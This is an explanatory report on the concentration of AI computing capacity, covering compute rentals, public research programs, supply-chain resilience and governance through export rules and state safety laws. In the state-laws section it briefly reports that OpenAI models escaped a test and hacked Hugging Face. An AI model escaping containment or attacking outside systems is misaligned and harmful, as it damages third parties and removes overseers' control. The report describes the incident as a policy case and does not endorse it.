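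Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is an unusually direct case of a developer renting from a competitor, because the owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models. The contract also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, over 60% of the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic reportedly expected to spend on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

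Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. *How Large is the AI Circle?* (Tunguz, 2026) derives a price of $5.27 per chip-hour from SpaceX's stock market filing. That is 40% below the October spot price of a B200, but Colossus 1 consists largely of older chips, and an H100 on a one-year contract cost only $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April. Anthropic probably did pay extra, which is understandable because it needed hundreds of thousands of working chips at once when almost nobody had any to rent.

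SpaceX rented out capacity that it now needs. In December 2026, Musk wrote that the company "desperately" wanted to rent chips to run Grok, so that it could use all the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. A contract with a competitor can therefore secure a tenant's access for its term, even when the owner needs the chips. But the shortage also gives SpaceX a strong reason to take the chips back when the contract ends, or to charge much more for them.

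### What academics have

There are few surveys of academics' access to computing power, and the best known are now mainly of historical interest. Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). More respondents named talent than computing power as the main constraint on their work.

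Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The sample is small, and people who are short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

The same paper also tested how much academics can do with the hardware they have. It found that Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, could be reproduced on four GPUs in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. Four GPUs for 18 days is 1,728 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,700 at the October 2026 price for an H100. Most university groups could pay that. They can study how models learn, or test new methods on small ones, but they can't check whether the results hold for models trained on 100,000 chips. To study the largest models, academics mostly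 have to rely on whatever access the developers give them.

### Public programs for AI

The United States has been planning a shared resource for these researchers for years. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. Payments under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would reach that sum in about two months at the full rate.

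NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies, so its size depends on what they are willing to contribute. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology over two years. At $2.74 an hour, the full amount would rent only about 625 H100s for those two years. In 2025, NSF invited proposals for an operations center to take the resource beyond the pilot stage.

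California's CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. The state's AI law SB 53, signed in September 2025, calls for a consortium to plan the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law does not fund any chips, and its CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature provides money.

Europe is furthest along. By November 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories" and 13 "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *Europe’s AI Factories network to boost innovation for European Startups and SMEs* (2025). The factories combine access to a supercomputer with training and technical help, and the antennas connect other countries to them. EU Reporter writes that the EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion.

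The AI factories give priority to startups and other small companies and require little paperwork, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). A company that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours can apply about twice a month and get an answer within ten working days, according to the call published by Granted AI. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is enough to run about 70 chips for a month and would cost $137,000 at October's H100 price. The ten-day wait is much shorter than the months that scientific review takes, and it suits startups, which can't plan a year ahead.

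The capacity is still modest. JUPITER has 23,500 H100e. Based on their chip counts, MareNostrum 5 in Spain has about 4,500, Leonardo in Italy 4,400 and LUMI 2,300. Together the four machines have about 35,000 H100e, or 2.4% of Colossus 2's capacity, and AI users share them with climate scientists, physicists and other users. HammerHAI, one of the first machines that EuroHPC has bought specifically for an AI factory, was due to start work in the second half of 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

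A few projects get much larger shares. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that develops open European language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours across the four machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That equals about 1,140 chips running for a year, though many of them are older than the H100. The winner of a 2026 competition to build a European frontier model gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On the four machines alone, that would be about 870 H100e. This is generous by academic standards, but OpenAI used about 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025.

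EuroHPC and several countries will buy access time on the planned gigafactories instead of owning all the hardware, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). These public bodies can still decide which researchers and companies get the time.

### The case for large owners

Concentrated ownership also has advantages for users. Large owners pay less per server and can spread the cost of engineers, buildings and spare parts over more chips. They can also keep chips busier because their customers need them at different times, whereas a university cluster may be half idle in summer and have a long queue before a conference deadline.

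Renting also spares users the capital. An H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000 to buy, before the server around it, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Spheron rents out GPUs and so has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic supports it for short projects. At $30,000 a chip and a rental price of $2.74 an hour, the two cost the same after

$30,000 ÷ $2.74 ≈ 10,900 hours, or 15 months of continuous use

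A buyer also has to pay for servers, electricity and staff, so the real break-even point comes later. For a team that needs 1,000 chips for one month, renting costs about $2 million, while buying costs at least $25 million. Without a rental market, most startups could not train models.

These are strong arguments for renting, but weaker ones for having only a few owners. Large owners pass their savings on when they have to compete for customers. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell by about 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, when cloud companies had unused chips and several competed for each customer. Once chips ran short, the same companies raised prices, asked for more money in advance and chose which customers to serve, although they had bought many of those chips years earlier at a fixed cost.

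## What concentration does to resilience

A customer of a large cloud company depends on its prices and on its machines working. The cloud company in turn depends on a chip designer, a factory and a few memory makers. A failure at any of these can stop chips that are already running or cut off the supply of new ones, and the two have quite different effects.

### Running chips and new supply

The world's AI capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If all deliveries had stopped then, the existing chips would have kept working. Running capacity could even have risen from about 16 million to 20 million H100e as owners started using chips they had already received. But the total stock of chips would have stopped growing at once.

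One way to compare the two kinds of loss is to ask how long ago the stock was as small as the loss would leave it. If the stock triples every year and a share s of it disappears, the world is set back by

12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 3 months

| Event | Running capacity lost | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Colossus 2 | 4% | 2 weeks |
| Loss of the five largest AI sites | 14% | 7 weeks |
| Loss of every chip Google owns | 25% | 3 months |
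| Loss of every Nvidia chip | 65% | 11 to 12 months |
| No deliveries for a year | none | 12 months |

The site shares are from November 2026 and the others are from the end of 2025. A year without deliveries would set the world back about as far as losing every Nvidia chip, although no services would go down. The calculation treats all capacity as interchangeable, so it understates the harm to a company whose models ran on the lost chips.

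### A software error at Amazon

In October 2025, an error in DynamoDB, an Amazon database that many other services need, disrupted much of the company's cloud for 14 and a half hours. Amazon's services find each other through DNS, the internet's address system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program were updating DynamoDB's addresses. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses.

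Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers in Northern Virginia had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers had trouble starting new servers there for almost 11 hours.

Servers that were already running kept working, so a training run in progress could probably have continued if it didn't need the database or more servers. But users also have to be able to reach a service, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

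Some customers also couldn't log in to Amazon's management console in regions outside Virginia, and a data analysis service rejected one type of login worldwide for an hour and a half because it relied on a system in Virginia. Having many sites therefore protects an owner less against software errors than against fires or power cuts.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain when it hit nearby. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that an accident in one leaves the others running. In Bahrain the damage affected several zones, and the whole region went offline after a second zone failed in April.

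In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than 130 services in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted then, and that Amazon had restored five in each place. Amazon says most customers had already moved elsewhere.

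These were ordinary cloud facilities, and AI data centers tend to be much larger and more expensive. Hindustan Times gives a cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. At that price, replacing Colossus 2 would cost more than $60 billion, and its owner would also have to find 550,000 chips.

The attacks may also affect where companies build next. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease. Amazon and Microsoft were still going ahead with their plans in Saudi Arabia. If other companies build in the United States instead, their chips will be farther from Iran, but even more of the world's capacity will depend on one country.

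### The largest designer and the largest owner

Nvidia designed about 65% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and Google owned about 25%. The only overlap is the 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips that Google owns, so the capacity exposed to a fault in Nvidia's products, a failure at Google, or both is

13 + 5 − 1.2 = 16.8 million H100e, or 84% of the world total

Only 6% is exposed to both. A customer that divides its work between Google's TPUs and another cloud's Nvidia chips is therefore fairly well protected against either failure. If it divides the work among Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave instead, it can survive an outage at one of them, but a flaw in Nvidia's chips or drivers could affect all three.

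Both percentages are upper bounds on what a single failure would realistically stop. A hardware fault usually affects one generation of chips. Several generations can share the same software, but owners run different versions and install updates at different times, and many faults slow chips without disabling them.

The overheating of Nvidia's early Blackwell racks shows how such a fault can spread. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks, according to reports cited by Epoch AI, and at least some of these orders were later canceled or delayed. The design problem affected four of the largest owners at once, but it disrupted new supply, not the older chips they already had. Blackwell chips then made up about a tenth of the stock. By mid-2026 they accounted for half of its peak operations, so a fault that disabled the whole generation would now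 be far more serious.

Google's 25% share of installed AI computing capacity is an upper bound on how much would be lost if the company failed. Its chips are spread over many sites, and an outage that reached all of them would probably be temporary. If Google went bankrupt, the chips would still exist and another company would want to run them.

The upper bounds apply only to the world as a whole. Individual users can be much more exposed, as Anthropic was at the end of 2025 because it relied on Amazon's Indiana campus.

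### One manufacturer behind rival chips

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon compete, but TSMC makes the AI chips of all four. The four designed about 97% of the AI capacity sold from 2022 to 2025, according to estimates that cover the five main designers. Huawei supplied the rest, and its current chips come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, AI chip manufacturing scores about 9,300, compared with 4,870 for design and 1,260 for ownership.

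TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is lower. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% of revenue. IDC (2026) forecasts 44% for the year, using a broader definition that includes companies that manufacture their own designs. Both figures cover chips for phones, cars and much else, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

| Market | Largest | Second | Third |
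|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | Samsung 5.9% | SMIC 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix 50% | Samsung 33% | Micron 18% |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 | Samsung 38% | SK Hynix 29% | Micron 21% |

A chip designer can't easily switch from TSMC to another manufacturer, because its engineers would have to adapt the design to a different process, and few companies have a suitable one. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel both brought products made with 2-nanometer technology, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did. Tesla has ordered $16.5 billion worth of AI chips from Samsung. But these alternatives are small. TSMC's second-quarter revenue was 12 times that of Samsung's contract chipmaking business.

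Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that packaging limited output even more than making the chips did. TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS to mount the processor and its memory side by side. Nvidia had secured about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with Google's TPUs is less exposed to faults in Nvidia's designs, but its new chips still depend on the same packaging lines.

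If TSMC stopped production, every chip already in a data center would keep running, but almost all growth in AI computing capacity outside China would end once the chips in transit and in storage had reached their owners.

### Three makers of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a specialized form of the DRAM that computers use as working memory, is the main bottleneck for Huawei. Three companies sell nearly all HBM. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Revenue shares are only a rough guide to how much memory each company supplies.

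The market has become less dependent on SK Hynix but no less dependent on South Korea, where both SK Hynix and Samsung are based. Samsung is also the second-largest contract chipmaker, so it is the obvious alternative to both TSMC and SK Hynix.

If losing SK Hynix halved the supply of new AI chips for a year, a stock that would otherwise have tripled would still double, a setback of a little over four months. The other two manufacturers could do little to help at first. Revenue from all DRAM rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but shipments grew by only about 4% from the previous quarter, according to IT之家's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Manufacturers don't expect major new plants to start production before 2028.

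China's CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Its share could fall further as Korean manufacturers start shipping a new generation of HBM.

### The helium shock

The war with Iran also disrupted the chip industry's supply of helium, which draws heat away from silicon wafers during production. Drone strikes forced Qatar's Ras Laffan complex offline on 2 March 2026, which removed about 30% of the world's helium supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had already blocked exports. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute.

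East Asian chipmakers were highly vulnerable. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier. The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

Even so, chip production seems to have continued almost normally. TSMC shipped more wafers in the second quarter than in the first. SK Hynix said it had diverse helium suppliers and enough in stock. In November, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any plant closing, though one American chipmaker reported that a supplier was rationing helium. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and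 Japan*).

The drawbacks were higher prices and a new dependence. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that spot prices tripled and that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. The disruption is also far from over. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy has extended its suspension of gas contracts into early December and that about 17% of its liquefied natural gas capacity will be out of service for three to five years.

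The episode is reassuring about helium, but less so about TSMC or HBM. Chipmakers could buy helium from another country within months, but a new supplier of advanced chips or memory needs years to build a factory.

### What large owners can absorb

Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move to the company's data centers in Europe or the United States. A cloud company with one site would have had nowhere to send them. Amazon also has the money to rebuild. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts its infrastructure budget for 2026 at $220 billion. Large owners can afford 24-hour security teams. Several of them also use chips from more than one designer, while CoreWeave and SpaceX rely almost entirely on Nvidia.

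Splitting up the large owners would therefore not fix the most widely shared weaknesses. If a thousand small companies each owned an equal part of the world's Nvidia chips, the failure of one would hardly matter, but a fault in Nvidia's products would still expose 65% of the world's capacity. Many of the small companies would probably also be slower than the large owners to install security fixes.

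Spare sites are less useful for AI than for ordinary cloud services because the owner also needs spare chips, and in early 2026 cloud companies had hardly any to rent. A large owner can still free up chips by pausing less urgent work. Google, for example, could interrupt its own research to keep paying customers online, while a neocloud that has rented out every chip can help one customer only by cutting off another.

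### Debt and the failure of a neocloud

Financial trouble can spread between owners that share no hardware at all. A neocloud that borrows against its rental contracts is safe as long as the customers pay and the next contract brings in enough. For an H100 that costs $30,000, the rent needed to recover the price of the chip is

at $3.05 an hour (early 2023): about 9,800 hours, or 13 months

at $1.70 an hour (October 2025): about 17,600 hours, or 24 months

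before servers, electricity and interest, and assuming that the chip is rented out all the time. Rents have risen since, but an owner that borrowed on the assumption of today's prices would be in trouble if they fell as far again.

If CoreWeave failed, its chips, about 4% of the world's capacity, would keep most of their usefulness, and its lenders would have good reason to keep them running or sell them quickly. Its customers would still face uncertainty about their contracts, and those that had paid in advance might lose money.

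A more serious risk is that one large customer runs short of money. OpenAI rents from five large cloud companies, so if it couldn't pay, all five would lose income at once. Others could then rent the chips it gave up, probably at lower prices, which would make it harder for neoclouds to repay their loans.

Hyperscalers are better able to survive such a slump, but they have less money to spare than their size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that annual investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, and that capital spending now takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion. If they had to stop increasing that spending, computing capacity would still grow, but more slowly. The world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, and adding the same amount in 2026 would still have enlarged the stock by two thirds.

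## What concentration means for governing AI

A government that wants to supervise AI chips has to deal with very few companies, because one manufacturer makes nearly all of them and one designer sells most of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes controlling computing power an unusually good way to regulate AI. Critics of the large technology companies worry that the same concentration lets these firms dictate terms to customers and regulators.

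### Four properties of computing power

AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power. Sastry and colleagues think computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

AI computing capacity is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips, along with the power lines and cooling equipment to support them. A state could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a building doesn't reveal which models run there. Working from outside, Epoch AI has found sites with an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI capacity, and a government that can demand records should be able to find more.

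Access to computing power can be restricted because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users can't have the same chip time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy one after it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A finished AI model is nearly as hard to contain once its weights leak, because a copy runs on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules for developing models as well as for using them.

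Regulators can also measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their specifications. However, the usefulness of the total depends on the unit, and peak operations per second do not account for memory or networking.

The concentrated supply chain is probably the most important of the four properties. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips outside China, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government with authority over one of these companies can set conditions for everyone further down the chain. But some chips are smuggled or rented offshore after the first sale, so controlling that sale does not guarantee control over later use.

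### How a cloud company could check its customers

Sastry and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out chips should verify who their customers are, as banks have to. The cloud company would also add up the chip time each customer uses and tell the regulator when the total passes a threshold. Most cloud companies already have this total because they bill by the chip-hour. If a model caused serious harm, the regulator could ask the cloud company to shut it down and say who was running it.

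Concentration makes it practical for cloud providers to check their customers and report on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the large-scale capacity outside China, so a few compliance departments could cover a big part of the market. But one cloud company often rents chips from another and resells the capacity, so the checks would have to identify the final customer. They would also miss companies that run their own models on their own chips, as Google and Meta do, because no outside provider can report them.

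Finding out what a customer is doing is much harder. A chip receives only a stream of low-level instructions, and inspecting a customer's work could expose trade secrets or personal data. Network traffic offers a clue, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Training and serving users also produce different patterns of computation, but that difference is probably shrinking, because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text, much as it does for users.

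A less intrusive option is for the chips to keep encrypted logs that a developer could later show to inspectors without handing over the model. Sastry and colleagues describe many of these techniques as being at an early stage.

### When the supervised companies are too powerful

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group critical of the large technology companies, made the opposing case in its 2023 report *Computational Power and AI*. It argued that the need for scarce computing capacity makes developers dependent on Nvidia and a few cloud companies, which can then shape what others build. The report proposed, among other remedies, separating the layers of the industry so that no company could dominate several at once. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission later raised similar concerns about the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

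These companies also know more about AI than the officials who regulate them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. There are also few outside experts. Three of the eight primary authors on the paper by Sastry and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and two contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't prove bias, since both works propose rules that would bind those companies. But a regulator would have trouble finding advisers with no ties to the industry.

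Sastry and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They list centralization of power among the risks of their own approach. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using such controls only where preventing harm in advance is justified.

Defenders of large owners point to economies of scale, but these don't settle who should have power over access. A better reply to the critics is that oversight doesn't need concentrated ownership in the first place. It needs concentrated manufacturing, which would remain even if the cloud companies were much smaller. Suppose every owner of at least 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) had to report to a regulator. With about 36 million H100e running worldwide in November 2026, there could be at most

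36 million ÷ 10,000 = 3,600 such owners

and in practice far fewer, because the largest have millions each. Banking regulators deal with more firms than that. Governments can therefore encourage more companies to own chips without giving up oversight, and the ease of supervising five hyperscalers is a poor reason to protect them from competition.

### Competition cases

Competition authorities had opened several cases by the end of 2025, but none of the cases described here had forced a company to change how it sells AI computing capacity.

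In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is weak evidence about competition. Press reports in 2024 described a US Justice Department investigation of Nvidia, but the department had brought no case by the end of 2025.

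The European cases concern cloud companies. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British cloud spending, and it recommended a further investigation that could lead to binding rules for both. In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether to apply the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful online platforms, to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year.

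A competition case that takes a year is quick, but the industry's stock of chips can triple in that time. The European cases also cover all kinds of cloud services, and market shares for those may differ greatly from shares of AI chips.

### Export licenses and chip location

Export licenses mainly affect chip designers. Under the US rules of October 2023, exporting a chip to many destinations requires a license if its total performance exceeds a limit or its performance is too high for its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the second test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including most of Nvidia's, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. They do little to limit Huawei's output and don't restrict the installation of chips in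 the United States.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted close allies and allowed small shipments elsewhere, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s per recipient per year. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies with the broadest authorization would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

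The replacement is narrower and requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk that chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. In the first five countries, companies with an American parent don't need a license if the required monthly reports are filed. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia subject to those reports, while a Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a US licensing decision. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also favors the largest owners of computing capacity.

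It could also entrench the largest chip designers. Factories now need a license to ship certain advanced chips for designers that the US government has neither approved nor authorized. Designers based in Israel and some other countries can't qualify as authorized, so those not already approved face immediate disruption.

A license says where a chip should go, and a location check could confirm that it is still there. The chip would hold a secret key and use it to answer a message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

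distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to respond. Rerouting the signal only adds delay, so a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key to make the chip appear closer than it is.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. Nvidia announced optional software for this in December 2025. Such checks could detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese customer is using a chip that stays in Malaysia.

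### The rule on remote access

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to October 2023, when the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether the ban covered renting them. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but apparently could use them in Southeast Asian data centers, and demand there soared.

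A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives a company from China, or from one of about 20 other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. At 15,832 units per H100, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

"Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It must find out whether the data center checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers training a model on behalf of a restricted company, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by hiring a foreign firm to do the work.

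A data center owner that bought its chips for local customers also needs authorization if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Owners that already had such Chinese customers must get a license within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027.

The rule leaves several gaps besides data centers in the United States. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected owners. That would be a poor way to train a large model but might be adequate for running one that is already trained.

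Its legal basis is also open to question. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The department now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

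Data centers may comply however a court would rule. Those that serve Chinese companies without a license face restrictions on future chip exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because Nvidia is so dominant and Google is only starting to sell TPUs, an owner that loses access to American chips has almost no other supplier, which makes this the clearest case of concentration making a rule enforceable.

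### State laws for developers

The state laws apply to the companies that train models, whether they own or rent their chips. They therefore cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which hardly appear in the ownership figures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

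In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53, California's first AI safety law, didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a model as a frontier model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the omission on the law's reliance on this threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

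On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published much stronger recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). It could also limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger risk to the plan than Congress overriding it.

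A cap on AI-run research would be difficult to check. The state could estimate a company's total capacity from its chips, but not how much of it goes to research, since the same chips can serve customers in the morning and test new training methods in the afternoon. Inspectors would need the company's internal records.

### Why a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses capable models

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to McCandlish, some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. A law that relies only on a 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss some of the year's strongest models.

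The scale of these thresholds is easier to grasp in chips. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed at 16 bits, 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 40%) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 70 million hours on one chip

The rental costs below use the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, and the last column assumes that all of Colossus 2 could work on one model.

| Operations | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on 758 H100s | Time on Colossus 2 |
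|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | $19 million | 13 months | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | $192 million | 11 years | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 700 million | $1.9 billion | 106 years | 20 days |

A company that rents as many chips as the remote-access rule allows without a license would need about 11 years to reach California's threshold, while SpaceX could reach it in a weekend. The size of a site therefore shows which developers could train a model above the threshold, but not which have.

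Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold would burden small developers and give the large laboratories an advantage. He compares it with leading models, which use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

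Sacks has a point about cost, since a startup could spend $19 million on one training run. But a revenue threshold like New York's would exempt such a company, and Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers. His figure of 10²⁷ is also at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations after

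12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 15 months

A government that only counts chips has the same problem. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year while each operation becomes six times as productive, the world's effective training capacity grows almost 16-fold. This figure is rough because not every developer has the best methods, but the government would clearly miss most of the change.

The TOP500 would be an even worse warning system. Its combined speed rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, and sites such as Colossus 2 don't appear on it.

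One alternative is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. A lower loss or a higher score on Anthropic's capability index indicates a better model.

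| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

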